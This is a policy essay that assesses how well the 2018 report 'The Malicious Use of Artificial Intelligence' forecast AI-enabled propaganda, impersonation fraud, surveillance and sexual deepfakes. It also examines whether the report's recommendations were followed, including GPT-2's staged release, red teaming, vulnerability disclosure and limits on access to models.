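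Influence operations began using AI within the report's five-year forecast period. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated profile photos. In February 2023, at the end of the period, the research company Graphika described pro-Chinese videos with AI-generated newsreaders, none of which had attracted more than about 300 views. More recent operations are better at finding an audience. Ahmed reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 invented stories, credited to seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some of the outlets published them. Even so, Bengio and colleagues write that investigations by AI companies have found little evidence of people widely sharing such content, and that AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of what fact-checkers and platforms flag as misleading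 on social media.

There is no good evidence that AI propaganda has changed the outcome of an election. Romania's constitutional court mentioned AI in its December 2024 ruling that annulled the first round of the presidential election, but the intelligence files behind the decision mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, which do not require AI.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that the fears are overblown because misinformation is limited by demand rather than supply. Most people see little of it, and those who seek it out already have plenty. More realistic fakes add little if crude ones already satisfy that audience, and better messages still have to reach people who are mostly not paying attention. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that distributing content often costs more than producing it.

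The counterargument is that such effects would be very hard to detect. An experiment would need about 160,000 voters to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point shift in an evenly split vote, yet a shift that small can decide a close election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists the technology's effectiveness as an open question after the midterms. Models also keep improving. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training.

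The sceptics have the stronger case on elections so far. Their point about reaching an audience is weaker for chatbots, which people seek out and talk to at length. An outside propagandist can't easily exploit this, but the company or government that controls a chatbot could. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" raised a similar concern in 2018, warning that media platforms could manipulate opinion by promoting some content and burying the rest.

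### Impersonation for money

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" classed impersonation fraud under digital security and suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat. Voice fraud came first, in March 2019, when criminals posing as a German chief executive persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer €220,000. The company's insurer said they had used AI to copy the executive's voice. Video fraud followed in January 2024, about a year after the report's five-year window closed. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and then sent the criminals about $25 million.

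The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, is the best official source on the scale of such fraud. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.9 billion total). Investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to fake celebrity endorsements, accounted for about 71% of the AI-related losses. Scams like the one at Arup, in which criminals pose as a company's executives or suppliers, accounted for $30 million of the AI-related losses, only 1% of all losses from that type of fraud. Calls that imitate a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million.

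These figures do not measure how much money AI helped criminals steal. The FBI notes that many victims don't realise AI was involved, so the true total may be far higher. But a victim who mentions AI may be mistaken, and many of these scams would have worked without it. The bureau did not record AI as a category before 2025, so its data can't yet show a trend. The forecast was right about the method, and the harm to some victims is severe, but the share of fraud that depends on AI could plausibly be several times the official figure or well below it.

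### Surveillance and predictive policing

In the report's surveillance scenario, a man called Avinash posts rants about corruption and orders materials for a protest, including smoke bombs. The next day a police officer arrives at his office because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. People have discussed this scenario much less than the deepfakes, but it was closer to what governments were doing.

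China was already doing worse eight months before the report came out. Leaked documents published in 2019 show that in one week of June 2017, a police data system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to re-education camps and arrested 706 more. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found him within days, apparently using facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights.

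The practice has since spread and become more automated. In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its rules on headscarves. That October OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked for help designing surveillance tools, including one to track the movements of Uyghurs. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report described a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to silence critics abroad. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that the problem would be worst in authoritarian states, and it is, but democracies use similar methods. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas.

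Prediction has worked much less well than in the story, where the officer tells Avinash that the system is 99.9% accurate. The Markup, a news organisation, checked 23,631 crime predictions that one program made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. Even a system that was right about 99.9% of people would, in a city of ten million with 1,000 violent plotters, flag about 10,000 innocent residents along with 999 plotters. Since February 2025 the EU has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Britain has not, and in 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the British government was studying whether data could predict who would commit murder.

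The surveillance forecast has the best record of the political forecasts. The surveillance happened on time, at a large scale and with severe harm. The forecast deserves only limited credit, though, because much of this surveillance had already begun by 2018, and because a government can frighten its critics even with an inaccurate system.

### Sexual deepfakes

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" mentions sexual deepfakes in a single passage, written as the first face-swapped pornography was spreading on Reddit in late 2017. It treats the pornography as an early sign that people might stop trusting video, and as an example of how platforms can restrict a harmful technique. It does not discuss how the pornography affects the women in the videos.

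The imbalance was visible by 2019, when the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Bengio and colleagues cite a more recent survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Some victims never find out, and others may be wrong about how an image was made. Most "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a nude one, explicitly target women, and schools report that pupils use them on classmates. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that the chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Not all of these images were nude or depicted real people.

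Governments have responded more firmly to sexual deepfakes than to political ones. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes in 2024 and creating them in 2026, and South Korea has banned even watching them. No US federal law regulates AI in campaign ads. More than 30 states do, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, but most only require disclosure.

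The report's most serious error of emphasis on deepfakes was to give so little space to sexual ones, probably because it treated fake video mainly as a means of deception. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake, so better authentication would not have prevented most of the harm.

### Whether people are harder to protect than computers

The authors also expected that it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. The FBI's figures support this less strongly than they first appear to. In 2025 the bureau recorded losses of $17.7 billion from online fraud and $518 million from crimes it classes as cyber threats, such as ransomware and data breaches. But its ransomware figures usually leave out lost business and repairs, and many companies report no loss at all. Fraud was also the larger category before criminals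 had useful AI.

A better test is whether losses to deception or to hacking grew faster after 2023. The FBI report breaks losses down by year and type of crime for people aged 60 and over, the age group that lost the most. Between 2023 and 2025, their losses to the five costliest types of deception, led by investment fraud, rose by 123%. Their losses to cyber threats rose by 63%, which seems to confirm the hypothesis. But the bureau lists breaches of personal data separately, and if those count as hacking, hacking losses rose by 160%, faster than deception.

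Evidence about the defences supports the 2018 report more clearly. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, so viewers still missed nearly four in five. A company can fix a known software flaw on millions of machines with one update, but there is no equivalent fix for people's gullibility. However, attackers often get into computers by deceiving someone who has a password, so in practice a computer may be only as well protected as the people who use it.

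## Whether the recommendations were followed, and whether the report was the cause

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* makes four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses of AI. Researchers should consider how their work could be misused when deciding what to study and publish, and alert the right people when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practices from disciplines with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion, from civil society groups to national security experts.

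The first two recommendations respond to a worry that participants raised at the Oxford workshop. Policymakers who didn't understand the technology might write bad rules. Researchers who feared such rules, or feared for the field's reputation, might stay out of the debate and so make bad rules more likely.

This advice is so general that it would be hard not to follow, since a single meeting between a minister and an engineer would count as collaboration. The report's four priority areas for research are a better test because they name specific measures, although the report presents most of these as questions to investigate rather than firm proposals.

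| Research area | Measures to explore |
|---|---|
| Learning from cybersecurity | Red teaming, mathematical proofs about how a system behaves, confidential reporting of AI vulnerabilities, forecasts of dangerous capabilities, security tools, secure hardware |
| Openness | Risk assessment before publication, access through a central provider, sharing with trusted organisations only |
| Culture of responsibility | Education, ethical standards, protection for whistleblowers, more balanced public accounts of AI |
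| Technology and policy | Privacy protection, shared AI defences, monitoring of hardware, talent, code and data, new laws |

Judging the report's influence means asking whether anyone adopted a measure it recommended, whether a document links the adoption to the report, and whether the adoption would have happened anyway. The last question is the hardest to answer because the report collected ideas that were already circulating, and its 26 authors promoted those ideas in many other ways. Even good documentation may therefore show the authors' influence rather than the report's.

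### The House of Lords committee

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018, eight weeks after *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out. It recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants show that they understand how others might misuse it and say what they will do to prevent this. This resembles the earlier report's second recommendation but is stricter because funding depends on it.

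The committee cites the 2018 report in a footnote to the story that opens its own report. The story describes a day in the near future, and the footnote explains a fake email that imitates the writing style of the reader's partner. The passage leading up to the grant recommendation cites other sources, including written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute and testimony from two security specialists.

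The dates also make it unlikely that the report was the main cause. The Lords ordered the committee's text to be printed on 13 March, three weeks after the report appeared. But two of its authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, had already briefed committee members on "bad actors" in AI in Cambridge in November 2017. They told the members that researchers should consider every use of their work, not just the ones they hoped for. On the same visit, researchers at a sister institute suggested that around 1% of AI research was too open to misuse to publish.

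The authors probably influenced the committee, but mostly before they published anything. The idea also had other sources. Britain's main public funder of engineering research had encouraged applicants since 2013 to think ahead about the wider effects of their work.

The committee also repeated the Black Hat survey finding and garbled it further. Cylance had asked attendees about the coming 12 months, but the committee wrote that 62% believed hackers were already using machine learning.

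### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a model that writes text, is the closest match to anything the report proposed. *Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on eight million web pages. OpenAI released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

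OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the larger versions. It released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) treats the content of a release, its timing and its distribution as separate choices, and OpenAI restricted all three.

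The 2018 report is connected to this decision more through people than through citations. The announcement refers to the company's charter of April 2018, which predicted that security concerns would reduce its publishing, but does not name the report. The report is also absent from the 82 references in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's final account of the experiment. But three of the report's authors, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, co-wrote the announcement, and two more, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts. OpenAI's web post introducing the report had suggested assessing risks before publication and sharing some research with a few trusted organisations, and a year later the company did both. The day after the GPT-2 announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*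 that the report's lead author had been heavily involved in the decision.

This is the best evidence that the report had any effect, but the same people might well have made the same choice if they hadn't written it.

Many language researchers reacted badly. Some said that GPT-2 was only a bigger version of an existing model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to get publicity. Howard took the fears more seriously but doubted that the policy would stop the people most likely to misuse the model. He estimated that training one would cost between $50,000 and $100,000, which a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford but a small group working on defences could not. He also expected the delay to give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, and he ended up undecided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing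 that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

Other critics set out to prove that withholding the model was pointless. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica in August 2019. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had reproduced the full model, some of which also chose a staged release. Arguments for openness were not always consistent. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later justified the immediate release of his own team's model by arguing that such models were dangerous and that defenders therefore needed access to them.

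OpenAI reported in August that it had found no malicious use of the versions of GPT-2 released so far. Peter Eckersley, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment". It had no control group, so the lack of known misuse could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, or that OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own computers.

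OpenAI later distanced itself from the decision. In a 2025 account of its safety philosophy, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with caution "disproportionate" to its apparent power. Brundage, who had left the company by then, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* summarises his argument that GPT-2's release was itself incremental, and so consistent with the step-by-step deployment that OpenAI now favours. Brundage is right about the history. OpenAI wrote that it "didn't release the model", but it released all of it within nine months. OpenAI's later view is easier to defend on whether nine months was too long for a model this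 weak.

### What became standard and what lapsed

People now normally use the strongest models through a central provider. OpenAI adopted this arrangement for GPT-3 in June 2020 and did not plan another open language model until 2025, when its chief operating officer, quoted by Willison (2025), called the coming release "our first since GPT-2". OpenAI gave three reasons for the arrangement in 2020: it would earn money, few customers could run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off people who misused it. Only the third comes from the security debate. The 2018 report noted that companies were already selling image recognition this way, so the practice would almost certainly have spread without the report.

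Red teaming, which participants in the 2017 workshop considered clearly valuable, also became routine. Leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would do it, and the EU's AI Act requires it for the most capable general-purpose models. But the report had borrowed the practice from computer security, and security staff at AI companies could have introduced it on their own. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, the same year the report came out.

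Conferences were less consistent. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made authors discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. It also rejected four papers on ethical grounds, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of researchers that Dafoe co-wrote. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. A group of computer scientists had proposed something similar in March 2018, so the idea did not depend on the malicious-use report. In the survey, researchers who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support ethical review before publication, which may help explain why the stricter rule did not last in the field at large.

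The practice of reporting AI vulnerabilities is only partly established. Disclosure worked as intended when Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing their method for extracting part of a model, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. But OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty program, which rewarded people for reporting flaws, excluded prompts that make a model break its own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid for some of these prompts, mostly ones that could help someone make a weapon.

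Risk assessment before publication has shifted from research papers to models. Companies now assess a model before they release it, but often publish little about how they built it. In 2023 OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's design and training, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. The 2018 report had warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) raised a related concern, that institutions could suppress inconvenient research by exaggerating its dangers.

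The clearest case of a government following the recommendations is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which employs technical researchers to test models for the state. This matches the first recommendation exactly, but the institute was founded in 2023, five years after the report and a year after ChatGPT made AI a concern for prime ministers. Governments have also passed narrower laws, such as those on sexual deepfakes, a harm the report barely discussed.

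### The authors' later careers

Several authors later held positions that let them act on the report's advice. Amodei and Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei runs it. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind.

Most of these people were already prominent in the field, which is why they were at the workshop or on the author list, so not all of this can be credited to the report. Amodei, for example, had co-written a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016. Writing the report together may have helped them agree on a vocabulary and a list of measures, but it did not keep them in agreement for long. The most interesting disagreement about openness is between two of the co-authors, Clark and Dafoe.

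### Clark's second thoughts

In June 2024, Clark looked back at the GPT-2 decision in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better models and with less effect than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models so far was people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which was not on the list.

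Clark thinks he and his colleagues went wrong partly by asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology. Few such organisations exist, even among intelligence agencies. Misuse grew when the tools became simple enough for ordinary people to use, as with ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. He also regrets how little evidence OpenAI offered. It had tested whether readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

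He also suspects that the policy backfired. Withholding GPT-2 broke with the field's customs and annoyed people, who built similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. He thinks fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had published it.

His last objection is that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculates that the same training would have cost about $250 in 2024. Even if both figures are too low by half, the cost still fell more than a hundredfold.

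Clark concluded from this that people who can imagine a danger tend to be bad at predicting its date, scale and severity, yet use it to justify immediate action. He also thought that governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He had therefore become wary of licences for AI developers, a worldwide pause, new regulatory agencies and rules that make it harder to release large open models. But he wrote that strong regulation might become necessary if models kept improving as he expected. The only 2019 proposal he still fully endorsed was for governments to measure what AI can do and track its effects on society. Companies do a little of this when they report on the misuse of their own models.

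Clark's account of the timing agrees with the evidence on phishing and propaganda. His argument about replication is weaker, because security depends on when the public gets a model, not on how many copies exist. If OpenAI had published the full model in February 2019, everyone would have had it that day. Instead, the public waited about six months for the Brown students' replica. The policy would have backfired only if the irritation it caused also sped up the development of later, more dangerous models, and Clark offers no evidence that it did.

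The cost argument also proves less than it seems to. A 200-fold fall in five years is nearly threefold a year. At that rate, someone who could afford only a tenth of the original cost would have to wait a little over two years to train the model. Limits on access can't keep a capability scarce permanently, but they can delay its spread, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

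### When delay helps

Shevlane and Dafoe try to work out when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it, so those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a good solution exists, how many people will look for one and how easily it can spread.

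Software flaws do well on this test because programmers can often write and distribute a complete fix within weeks. Fixes are harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security, and that AI researchers had been too quick to borrow that field's arguments.

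This qualifies the third recommendation of the 2018 report, co-written by Dafoe, that AI should take computer security as a model. The report said to import practices only "where applicable", but both sides of the GPT-2 dispute ignored that condition. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and one of the Brown students complained that several months was too long because software companies often get only about one month.

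Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow, because otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. This is reasonable as ethics, but it doesn't help much in predicting what one laboratory can achieve alone, since other laboratories may not follow the rule. Their analysis also leaves out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as faster science, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

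### Whether access limits worked

The 2018 report forecast that developers and regulators would impose more and more limits on access to powerful AI, and that limiting the spread of code would not fully prevent misuse.

The first half was correct, which was not obvious when most researchers published everything. Companies began limiting access within the five-year window, with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Governments came later. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the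 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In Europe, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

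The second half was more likely to prove right, because hardly any security measure succeeds fully. The size of the gap between open and closed models is more informative. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The two estimates use different tests, so the difference between them may not mean much. Both leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

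The report gave the wrong reasons for the leak, however. It predicted that some developers would ignore the limits and that well-funded attackers would steal the code. Most of the leak since then has come from companies, many of them Chinese, that legally train their own models and choose to publish them. Stricter rules for American laboratories do not directly affect this, and better protection against spies does little to prevent it.

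Defenders can repair many software flaws in six months if they get the stronger model first and use it, but that time helps little against a cloned voice or a persuasive lie.
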